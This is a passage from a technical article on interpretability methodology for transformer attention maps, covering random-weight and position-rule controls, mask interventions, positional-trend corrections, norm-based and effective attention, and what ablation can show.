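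Leaving out the sink and rescaling the rest of the row to sum to one fixes this. The preferred token then has a ratio of 4.9. But rescaling hides how little attention these tokens receive. A head with 99% of its attention on the sink and one with 10% can look identical after rescaling. Clark and colleagues, for example, describe a BERT head in which direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator. If the separator were left out, the rows for those other words would seem to show preferences among tokens that actually receive little attention. A rescaled map should therefore come with the sink's original share of attention in each row.

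The rescaling can also be inaccurate with 16-bit weights. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If the sink's weight is 0.99, subtracting it from one can give a remainder that is wrong by up to 20%. Adding up the other weights directly is more accurate.

A ratio far from 1 shows that the scores in that row were unequal, so that layer's mask cannot be the only cause. The inequality need not come from training, because scores also vary noticeably in a wide untrained model.

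### Random weights over several seeds

The next test is to run the same input through the same architecture with random weights and calculate the same statistic. The mask, padding, position encoding, text length and amount of searching all have to match. If a researcher picks the best of 384 trained heads, the control should be the best of 384 random heads, since some random heads will fit almost any pattern a little by chance.

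One untrained model is not enough for comparison, because each has its own quirks. Li and colleagues fed random text to untrained GPT-2-style models with 1.2 billion parameters. With one random seed, the model's most frequent prediction was the same token at every text length they tried. Another seed produced a different token, also at every length. A researcher with only one of these models could mistake its most frequent prediction for a property of the architecture.

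*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) studied individual coordinates of the token vectors. It looked for 175 features in three language models, then repeated the search in randomly initialised versions, using a single seed. The random Qwen and Gemma models had none of the features, but the random Mistral model had 11. With only one seed, we can't tell whether 11 is typical of that architecture or unusually high by chance.

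With several seeds, the trained model's rank among the random ones gives a simple significance test. If *b* of *R* random models score at least as high as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With one random model, *p* cannot be lower than 0.5. It takes 19 to reach 0.05.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used this formula with a different control. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, they selected sets of 100 heads for attending to relevant parts of the image. They compared each set with random sets of heads from the same layers of the same trained model. In one test, they forced each set to attend to a chosen image region and measured how far this moved the model's answer. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. A comparison with only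 one random set could therefore have made almost any selected set look good or bad, depending on the draw. Two earlier studies of such heads each used only one random set.

Comparing the selected heads with randomly chosen heads from the same model shows whether the selected heads are unusual within that model. The randomly chosen heads have also been trained, so only a comparison with random weights shows whether the pattern needs training at all.

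A trained model and its random control are also comparable only if the researcher computes the same statistic from the same rows of the attention map in both. When Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads using two random halves of the same data, the two top-100 lists shared 96 to 99 heads. When they instead changed which tokens' rows they read, such as the question's tokens or only the last token of the prompt, a median of 49 heads stayed in the top 100.

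A pattern that is absent from every random model is learned, but it might still be specific to one training run. Retraining with new seeds tests this. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used nine training runs of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, with 154 checkpoints each, to test whether heads that help interpret ambiguous words appear at similar points in training and in similar places in the model. Heads cannot be matched across runs by number, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so head 3 in one run may have the same function as head 7 in another.

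### Simple position rules

Random weights are a weak control for claims about grammar or meaning. Related words often stand at a predictable distance from each other, so a head that has learned only to attend to the next word will find many related pairs and easily outscore a model with random weights.

Two 2019 studies of BERT tested for learned patterns by looking for heads that link a word to its parent, the word it depends on grammatically. An adjective's parent, for example, is usually the noun it describes. For each word, the studies took the other word that received the most attention from it as the head's prediction, excluding BERT's special tokens. They reported the best head for each type of grammatical relation.

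Clark and colleagues compared the 144 heads of the smaller BERT model with a fixed-offset rule, such as "the parent is always the next word", using the best offset for each relation. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, tested the 384 heads of the larger model and also a BERT with random weights. The table gives their accuracies in per cent, regardless of which of the two words attended to the other.

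| Relation | Random weights | Position rule | Trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb | 12.9 | 40.5 | 86.4 |
| Subject and verb | 16.8 | 40.4 | 60.7 |
| Determiner and noun | 12.6 | 56.7 | 96.3 |
| Adjective and noun | 11.1 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 11.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 |

The results for direct objects and adjectives are each about 73 points higher than with random weights, but the position rule accounts for 93% of the gain for adjectives and only 38% of the gain for direct objects.

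A head that scores about as well as the rule is not necessarily following it, because the two could be right about different words. The cases where the rule fails are more informative. If the rule is right in a share *r* of cases and the head in a share *a*, the head must be right in at least

$$\frac{a-r}{1-r}$$

of the cases that the rule gets wrong. This minimum is 77% for direct objects and 25% for adjectives. The true figures may be higher, and counting those cases directly would give them.

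Testing a head on several relations can also help show whether it does more than attend to a fixed position. In Clark and colleagues' study, the best head for nouns that modify other nouns was in the fourth layer and scored 70.4%. The rule "next word" scored 70.2%, so the head might simply attend to the next word. But the same head also linked passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was quickly eaten", to their verbs with 82.5% accuracy. The best fixed offset for that relation was again the next word, which scored only 40.5%, so the head could not have been attending to the next word every time.

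An attention head should be compared with the best simple rule for the task. Clark and colleagues tried three simple ways of linking a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention. Picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A short list of rules about matching words, number and gender reached 69%. The best BERT head reached 65%, which is far better than picking the nearest mention but slightly worse than the list of rules.

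The evidence for whole sentences was weaker. Htut and colleagues built a complete dependency tree from each head's attention map and compared it with a right-branching tree, which links each word to the next. The trained models usually did better than the right-branching tree, but not by much, even though the method gave them the correct root word of each tree. Similarly, Clark and colleagues' best single head found the right parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

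Grammatical information could still be spread over many heads. To test this, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict each word's parent from the maps of all 144 heads. Some versions also used GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector.

| Information available | Correct parents |
|---|---|
| None (always the next word) | 26% |
| Maps from BERT with random weights, word vectors | 30% |
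| Distance between the words, word vectors | 58% |
| Maps from trained BERT | 61% |
| Maps from trained BERT, word vectors | 77% |

The random BERT's maps added very little, even though it kept its trained word and position vectors. The trained maps appear to add 47 points when compared with the random BERT's maps, but 19 when compared with a classifier given only the words and the distances between them. The 19-point gain is the better estimate of what the maps contain beyond word identity and distance.

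### Changing the input while keeping the mask

The next test changes the text but not its length, so the mask and its baseline stay the same. Shuffling tokens is better than shuffling words, because retokenizing reordered words can change the number of tokens. Special tokens should stay where they are.

| Source of the pattern | Tokens shuffled | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
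| Mask alone | stays | stays | stays |
| Learned habit about position | stays | stays | usually stays |
| Learned response to a particular token | follows the token | disappears if the token is absent | spreads over all the copies |
| Learned response to grammar or meaning | breaks up | disappears | disappears |

The three inputs work best together. For example, the sink on the first token remains when the tokens are random but usually disappears when the whole text is one repeated token, so position alone is not enough to produce it.

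A more extreme version replaces the token vectors with random numbers. Heap and colleagues did this in trained models to see what interpretability scores meaningless input would produce, and the scores fell to about chance. Models with random weights but ordinary text scored much closer to the trained models than to this control. The similarity between the trained and random-weight models therefore came largely from the text, which would have been hard to tell from comparing those two alone.

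The test's main weakness is that models rarely see shuffled or random text in training. In such text, a head that normally links verbs to their objects may have nothing to link and attend to a sink instead. The first column then gets brighter, although the mask and the head's positional bias haven't changed. Comparing the sink's share of attention before and after shuffling shows whether this has happened.

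Averaging over many random inputs isolates the effects of position, because the contributions of individual tokens mostly cancel. *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang et al., 2024) averaged the token vectors of several language models over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000. Some coordinates of the averaged vectors rose or fell steadily from start to end. One of the models had no position encoding, so its trend could only have come from the causal mask.

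### Changing the mask while keeping the input

Most models have both a causal mask and a position encoding, and an intervention can separate their effects. Yu and colleagues tracked one of the position-related coordinates in Mistral 7B while changing the mask and the position numbers in separate runs. In the first run, they cropped the causal mask so that tokens 400 to 600 could not attend to tokens 1 to 400. In the second, they left the mask alone and subtracted 200 from the position numbers of tokens 400 to 600. Cropping the mask strongly changed the coordinate for those tokens, while shifting the position numbers had only a minor effect.

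This is good evidence that the coordinate depends more on a token's place under the mask than on its position number. However, the crop was a larger change than the shift. The crop reduced token 500's allowed positions from 500 to 100, removing most of its context, while the shift kept all the context and did not change the distances among the shifted tokens. A larger shift or a smaller crop would make the comparison fairer. The result from the model without a position encoding independently supports the same conclusion.

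Changing the mask changes the baseline, the weight each visible token would get if attention were spread evenly. If a narrower mask leaves token 500 with 100 visible tokens instead of 500, this baseline rises from 0.002 to 0.01. Its weights on the remaining tokens then grow about fivefold, even if their relative sizes stay the same. An attention map recorded in the layer where the mask was narrowed needs to be corrected for this before it is compared with the original.

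Yu and colleagues avoided the problem in another experiment by changing the mask in early layers and recording attention in later ones. They gave Mistral 7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value for one key. Normally, the model paid less attention to the correct pair when it was in the middle of the list. The researchers then cropped the mask in layers up to the eighth so that the correct pair's tokens could no longer attend to the text before them, except for the first token.

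In layers 15 to 20, where the mask was unchanged, attention to the correct pair increased wherever the pair was in the list. When the pair was in the middle, attention to it came close to the level for a pair at the beginning. The mask in the earlier layers must have affected the later maps through the token vectors, since nothing else connected the two.

Changing the position numbers had weaker or different effects. Giving the correct pair the last pair's numbers increased attention to it somewhat, while giving it the first pair's numbers reduced attention to it if the pair was near the end. When Yu and colleagues changed the numbers only in the early layers, attention in the later layers hardly changed.

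Position may not be the only reason cropping worked. The crop also kept the pair's vectors from mixing with those of other pairs, which could make its key easier to recognise. As described earlier, a token in the middle of a text can become a sink if it cannot attend to earlier tokens. Keeping the first token visible may have prevented that here, but the experiment did not include a test of this.

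Yu and colleagues strengthened the case for the position explanation with another intervention. They kept the original mask and subtracted 0.3 from the position-related coordinate for one pair's tokens in layers 15 to 20. Attention to that pair rose above attention to the first pair in the list. This happened for the correct pair and also for another pair ten places later, so the rise cannot have come from making the right answer easier to recognise.

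The problem with all these interventions is that the model never trained with the altered mask. If a pattern disappears, the original mask may have produced it, or the altered mask may have made the model work badly. Yu and colleagues left the first token visible to keep the attention distribution stable, which suggests they expected problems if it were masked. Removing the causal mask from a trained text generator is a much bigger change, so a strange-looking map afterward is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

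To reduce this risk, the researcher can check whether the model still predicts ordinary text about as well as before, and can crop the mask by different amounts to see whether the pattern changes gradually or collapses suddenly. Applying the same crop to unrelated text shows how much disturbance any crop would cause. If the model was trained with document masks, a crop that imitates a document boundary also resembles its training conditions more closely than other changes do.

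Running the intervention on a model with random weights avoids the problem because that model has not adapted to any mask, but this shows only the mask's direct effect. Another solution is to train a small model with each mask, as Wu and colleagues did in their retrieval experiments. Each model is then adapted to its own mask, but the models may also differ in many other things they learned.

### Removing a positional trend

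Dividing by the mask-only baseline removes only the effect of the mask. Dividing by the average attention each position receives over many inputs is a broader correction, because it removes everything that depends on position alone.

Zhao and colleagues developed such a correction for LLaVA-1.5's preference for late image tokens. They treat the attention $a_i$ to image token *i* as a positional trend $b_i$ multiplied by a part that depends on content, $\hat{a}_i$. Dividing the recorded attention by the trend leaves the part they want:

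$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

The simplest estimate of $b_i$ is the average attention at position *i* over many images. Zhao and colleagues found this average noisy, and it only works for a fixed number of image tokens. They therefore fitted a smooth curve to it,

$$f(x) = \mu e^{\sigma x}$$

where *x* runs from 0 at the first image token to 1 at the last, μ sets the overall level and σ measures the strength of the trend. They tested the correction on the pruning method FastV, again keeping 128 image tokens. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

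| Attention used for ranking | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 59.6 |
| Divided by the raw average | 59.8 |
| Divided by the fitted curve | 61.7 |
| Divided by the fitted curve, padding excluded | 62.5 |
| No pruning | 63.1 |

The smooth curve recovered more than half of the performance lost to pruning, while the raw average recovered almost nothing and made the results worse on several benchmarks. Noise may explain this, as Zhao and colleagues argue. The raw average may also remove useful information, for instance if important objects tend to appear in certain parts of a photograph. A smooth curve with two parameters cannot fit such details, so it leaves them in.

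On the question-answering benchmark VQAv2, σ was 0.91 before the correction, so the last image token received about 2.5 times as much attention as the first. Pruning made the imbalance much worse. The curve fitted to how often FastV kept each token had a σ of 2.56, so FastV kept the last tokens about 13 times as often as the first. After the full correction, with padding excluded, σ was −0.01 for attention and −0.10 for pruning.

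In other cases the correction went too far. On a science benchmark, FastV's attention trend fell from 0.70 to −0.14. With another pruning method, HiMAP, the trend on VQAv2 fell from 0.99 to −0.34, so the last token received about 30% less attention than the first. A trend estimated on one set of inputs should therefore be checked on the inputs being corrected.

The correction does not show what causes the trend. The mask in that layer is not the direct cause, because the mask-only baseline is flat across an image that comes before the text. To test whether rotary encoding was responsible, Zhao and colleagues left it out when calculating the ranking scores. The average fell to 58.4, below the uncorrected result. But the model had learned its queries and keys with the encoding in place, so leaving it out probably also damaged the scores for content. The result therefore doesn't rule out that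 the encoding contributes to the trend.

### Testing one bright column

The following example applies all the tests to one pattern, using invented numbers. A head in a causal language model shows a bright column at position 96 of a 256-token map. The first 56 positions are padding, so the column belongs to the 40th of 200 real tokens, which is a line break. Its average attention weight is 0.30 across the 161 tokens that can attend to it, including itself.

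1. **Software checks.** The rows sum to one, the forbidden cells are zero, and running the text without padding gives the same column at position 40. The usual implementation faults would have failed at least one of these checks.
2. **Baseline.** Over those 161 rows, an even share averages 0.010, so the column is about 30 times as bright as the mask alone would make it. Using the row numbers of the padded map would have given 0.006 and an inflated ratio of 49.
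3. **Random weights.** The column attracted notice because it was the brightest after the first, so the fair comparison is with the brightest such column in any head of each random model. Over 19 seeds, the highest ratio is 2.1. The trained model ranks first out of 20, which gives a *p* of 0.05, and its lead is large. Training must have produced most of the column's strength.
4. **Position rules.** In 100 other texts, the brightest column after the first falls on the 40th token twice and on the first line break 91 times. A fixed position explains the pattern poorly.
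5. **Input.** Moving the line break to position 80 moves the column there. Shuffling the other tokens leaves it in place. Replacing the line break with a comma removes the column, and most of its attention goes to the first token.
6. **Mask.** In the early layers, the researcher blocks the line break from attending to any earlier token except the first. Its average weight in this head only changes from 0.30 to 0.31. The same crop leaves an ordinary word close to its baseline, and the model predicts the text about as well as before.
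7. **Positional trend.** Dividing by the average map of the 100 other texts leaves the column almost as bright, because their line breaks occur at many different positions. If all the texts had come from one template with a line break at the 40th token, the average would have contained the same column, and the division would have erased it.

The column is therefore a learned response to line breaks. The mask explains why it starts at row 40, but not why it is bright. If the column had stayed at the 40th token in the fifth test, regardless of the token there, it would have been a learned response to position. If the crop in the sixth test had made the ordinary word just as bright, the loss of earlier text might have mattered more than the line break, and the mask would have had more influence on where the column appeared.

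## Whether a learned pattern affects the model's output

The line-break column in the last example passed every test for a learned pattern, but none of those tests measured whether the model's predictions depend on it. A head's contribution to a token's vector depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors they multiply, but an attention map shows only the weights. A head can therefore learn a strong, stable pattern that adds almost nothing to the output.

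### Weights and the vectors they multiply

The output of one head for token *i* is a weighted sum,

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output matrix has converted it to the width of the model's token vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length of its whole term, $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of by the weight alone.

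Suppose a query attends to a separator and a word:

| Attended token | Weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Word | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The separator is nine times as bright in the attention map, but the word contributes more than twice as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that separators had large weights but made small contributions. Across all heads, the rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary words. The correction therefore matters most for the tokens that produce bright columns.

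The length of a term doesn't reflect its direction, so two long terms that point in opposite directions cancel even though each is counted as a large contribution. BERT also adds a learned constant to every value vector. The attention weights in a row sum to one, so this constant adds the same vector to the output whatever the attention pattern is, but it still affects the measured length of every term.

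Gradients give a different result. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how strongly each head's output responds to small changes in the vectors entering that layer. In 90% of heads, this sensitivity had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights. The two agree partly because, if the weights are held fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to $x_j$ is $A_{ij}$ times a matrix that is the same for every token. A value vector near zero therefore lowers the norm, which measures what the token adds now, but not the gradient, which measures how the output would respond if the token changed.

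The agreement weakened when Pascual and colleagues traced the heads' outputs back to the original input tokens. In BERT's later layers, most heads attended mainly to positions after the query. The vectors at those positions already contained information from earlier words, so the influence of the input was spread much more evenly than the attention in the maps.

### How an almost empty token can still matter

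A token that adds almost nothing can still change the output by taking attention away from other tokens. In the example above, let the separator's vector be (0.1, 0) and the word's be (0, 2). The effect of an intervention then depends heavily on how it changes the word's weight.

| Intervention | Head's output | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.09, 0.20) | – |
| Delete the separator's term, keep the word's weight | (0, 0.20) | 0.09 |
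| Mask the separator, so the word's weight rises to 1 | (0, 2.00) | 1.80 |
| Give both tokens a weight of 0.5 | (0.05, 1.00) | 0.80 |

The separator's own contribution is tiny, but its weight keeps the word's contribution at a tenth of its possible size.

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found a similar arrangement in a German-to-English translation model. To match words across the two languages, they paired each English word with the German token that had the highest average weight in the attention between decoder and encoder. Many words were paired with the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop. In each of five training runs, the model had learned value vectors of almost zero for one of these two tokens.

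They then set the recorded weights on both tokens to zero and chose the highest remaining weight. The table gives the alignment error rate, in per cent, against 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs.

| English word used for the comparison | Recorded weights | Norm-based measure | Sentence-final tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word the decoder receives | 29.8 | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| Word the decoder predicts | 47.7 | 41.4 | 39.3 |

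Masking the two tokens reduced the error by 6.3 and 8.4 points. The masking changed only how the researchers read the map, so the translations stayed the same. The correct alignments were often already in the map as the second-brightest cells.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the bright cells also carry information, because attention to an almost empty token lets the decoder rely on the English words it has already written. For instance, it can predict "gentlemen" after "ladies and" using little of the German. Consistent with this, 49% of prepositions and similar words gave most of their attention to the sentence-final tokens, compared with 4.5% of auxiliary verbs. Masking these tokens while the model runs, so that the other weights rise, would test the explanation more directly.

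### Effective attention

Even when no value vector is close to zero, part of an attention row may have no effect on the head's output. Let *T* be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$ for all *N* tokens, so that the output is *AT*. These vectors span at most as many dimensions as the head has, which is 64 in BERT. If the text has more tokens than that, some of the vectors are linear combinations of others, so some changes to the attention weights cancel exactly in the sum and leave the output unchanged.

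Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, use this to split the map into two parts:

$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel}T = 0, \qquad AT = A^{\perp}T$$

Each row of $A^{\parallel}$ lies in the left null space of *T*, the set of row vectors that give zero when multiplied by *T*. The remainder, $A^{\perp}$, is at right angles to that space and is called effective attention. For a head dimension of $d_v$, the null space has at least *N* − $d_v$ dimensions, which means at least 64 for a 128-token text in BERT. For texts of up to 64 tokens, the attention matrix usually has no removable part.

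Effective attention can contain negative numbers, and its rows need not sum to one. Brunner and colleagues also prove that, for texts longer than $d_v + 1$ tokens, other non-negative weights whose rows sum to one give the same output. Their proof assumes that every weight is above zero, but a mask sets some weights to zero.

Whether effective attention can be nonzero at a masked position follows from the definition. A row of $A^{\perp}$ is the projection of the recorded row onto the columns of *T*, so its entry for token *j* is

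$$a^{\perp}_j = f(x_j)\cdot (T^{\top}T)^{+}\,y$$

where *y* is the head's output for that query and the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The mask affects this expression only through *y*. A masked token therefore gets an effective weight of zero only if its value vector is zero or happens to be at right angles to $(T^{\top}T)^{+}y$.

For example, a one-dimensional head might have three tokens with values 1, 2 and 2. Under a causal mask, the second token can't attend to the third, so its recorded weights could be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The table includes a variant from *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) that keeps each row's sum at one.

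| Version of the second row | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (masked) | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded weights | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| Effective attention | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 1.5 |
| Variant with a sum of one | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| Effective attention over allowed positions only | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.900 | 1.5 |

The masked token gets the same effective weight as token 2 because their values are equal, even though the masked token's recorded weight is zero. A filled upper triangle in an effective attention map therefore does not show that the mask is broken, and the earlier check for forbidden cells applies only to recorded weights. The same problem arises with padding.

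To keep the masked cells at zero, the projection for each query can use only the value vectors of its allowed positions, as in the last row of the table. In a causal model with a head dimension of 64, this projection usually removes nothing from the first 64 rows of the attention map, however long the text is.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter standard, counting alternative weights only if the head could have computed them from its queries and keys. A softmax cannot produce negative weights or put weight on a masked position, so an effective attention map with either would not meet this standard. Effective attention shows which part of a row affects the output, but not which other weights the head could have produced.

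Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, applied the method to BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks and used a classifier to sort the maps by visual pattern. On four tasks, vertical stripes, which mostly reflect attention to separators and similar tokens, made up 28–36% of the ordinary maps but only 5–14% of the effective ones. On the fifth, the sentiment task SST-2, the share fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%. This may be because SST-2's sentences are short, which leaves little or nothing to remove. The classifier was trained on ordinary maps, so its classifications of effective maps, which can contain negative values, are less certain.

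In the final layer, separators and punctuation also lost most of their prominence on every task except SST-2, but the classification token at the start of the text did not. The norm-based analysis had found small contributions from all three. The two methods can disagree because effective attention does not discount a vector just because it is short. In the earlier example, the vectors for the separator and the word are independent, so the effective weights are still 0.9 and 0.1.

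### Readable patterns in a bracket task

A pattern that looks meaningful may also be unrelated to how the model solves its task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this with sequences of balanced brackets of several types, such as "[()]". To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the type of the last bracket still open. A natural solution is to attend to that bracket, which would make the attention map easy to read.

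They prove that a two-layer Transformer with a causal mask and a start token can generate such sequences at any length using perfectly even attention, so its maps are the same as the mask-only baseline. The value vectors of each matched pair cancel in the average, leaving information about the unmatched brackets for the feed-forward steps to use. In the training experiments, two-layer models predicted at least 97% of the closing brackets correctly, but their maps differed between random starting points almost as much as random maps do. The average squared difference was 2.20 for models with a position encoding, compared with 2.85 for random maps.

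Attention maps can be orderly without affecting the model's output. Whatever the query and key matrices in each layer are, setting the final output layer's weights to zero makes the output zero for every input.

The more telling example is a four-layer model trained to copy its bracket sequence, which it did with over 96% accuracy. One layer appeared to attend to particular bracket types, another to closing brackets, and a third to avoid one type. None of these patterns helps with copying, which requires only the token at the current position, already carried forward by the residual connection. In other four-layer models trained on the same task, some heads did attend to the current position, which fits the task.

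This is good evidence that readable patterns can be misleading, but copying is unusually likely to produce such patterns because, unlike most text prediction, it needs no information from other positions. Replacing the copying model's attention maps with the mask-only baseline would show whether its output depended on them.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about whether attention explains a model's output comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which predates most work on today's language models. The paper mainly tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time. A single attention layer on top combined the tokens' vectors into one vector, which the model used for its prediction.

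The first premise is that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients or the effect of removing the word. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was only about 0.37 for an LSTM. It rose to about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately. This suggests that the correlation was low partly because an LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found this part of the work convincing. Jain and Wallace warn that gradients and word removal are not a ground truth, and that many irrelevant words may lower the correlation.

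The second premise is that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. If they do not, each set of weights is an equally plausible explanation. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of trained models, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended heavily to the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the prediction the same. They found such alternatives for many texts, though rarely for patients the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few specific words decided those cases.

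Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the alternative weights did not come from any trained model. The attention layer learned together with the rest of the network, but the search treated the weights as if they could take any value. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes the same objection. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

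They also dispute that an explanation has to be the only one. For an IMDb review of average length, the model combines 179 weighted token vectors into a single prediction, which means many sets of weights will give the same result. The null space describes the same freedom. Jain and Wallace reply that if several explanations are plausible, the model should highlight all of them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the search by training complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked on two-class tasks, but the attention could not move as far as in the original search. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. The second premise therefore fails more clearly on simple classification than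 on tasks with more demanding outputs.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained the same networks with all attention weights fixed to be equal and compared F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Even attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
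| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They dropped the last two datasets, on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". However, the comparison shows only that a model trained with even attention can do nearly as well as one trained with learned attention, which may still depend on its learned weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) replaced the learned weights of a trained SST model, and the model's score fell from 84.2 by 2.8 points with even weights and by 5.0 with shuffled ones.

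Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. On IMDb, it scored 0.863 with even weights, 0.905 with weights from the LSTM and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to attend elsewhere. The LSTM's weights thus contained information about which words matter for the task. The exception was the anemia task, where the network scored almost the same with the LSTM's weights (0.931) as with the alternative weights (0.932). Even when the LSTM's weights help another network, this does not prove that the LSTM made its own predictions for the same reasons.

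The evidence from both sides applies only partly to language models. An LSTM classifier of this kind has one attention row per text, close to the output, whereas a Transformer has a row for every token in every head. Later layers of the Transformer can amplify, cancel or leave unused any one row's contribution.

### What ablation can and cannot establish

Ablation tests dependence directly by removing or replacing part of a running model and measuring the change in its output. The result depends on what exactly the researcher removes:

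- **The whole head.** Setting its output to zero removes the value vectors along with the pattern, so a large effect does not show that the pattern was responsible.
- **One token's column.** Deleting its terms measures what the token adds. Masking it before the softmax also includes the effect of redistributing its attention.
- **The pattern.** Replacing the map with the mask-only baseline keeps the value vectors and the total weight but removes all the head's preferences. Replacing it with the head's average map over many texts removes only the preferences specific to this text.

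If the output changes, the model depended on the removed part under those conditions, but the change does not show what information the pattern carried. As with an altered mask, the disturbance itself may also have caused the change, so it is important to compare the effect with that of equally large changes to other heads or tokens. The result can also depend on what is measured. In the earlier tests of Stable Diffusion 3, blocking the most attended tokens altered the images but not how well they matched their prompts.

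A small effect is also ambiguous. If two heads supply the same fact and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, but removing both causes an error. A pattern may also matter only for inputs missing from the test. For example, the earlier finding that attention to visual sinks can be removed without changing a model's answers covers only the questions tested.

Letting the rest of the model adapt can reverse the conclusion. Wen and colleagues compare two studies from 2019. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time and found that the most important heads were usually not the readable ones. Voita and colleagues removed heads gradually while continuing to train the model, and found that most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies define importance differently. Ablating heads without further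 training measures what the existing model relies on, while removing them during training measures what a model can do without, though the surviving heads may no longer do what they did before.

For the line-break column in the earlier example, a researcher could delete the line break's terms in that head and measure the change in prediction error on many texts. The researcher could then mask the line break in the same head, which raises the other weights, and measure the error again. If only the second change increases the error, the column matters mainly because it keeps attention away from other tokens. If neither change does, the researcher would need to repeat the test on all heads with a similar column before concluding that the model does not use the pattern.
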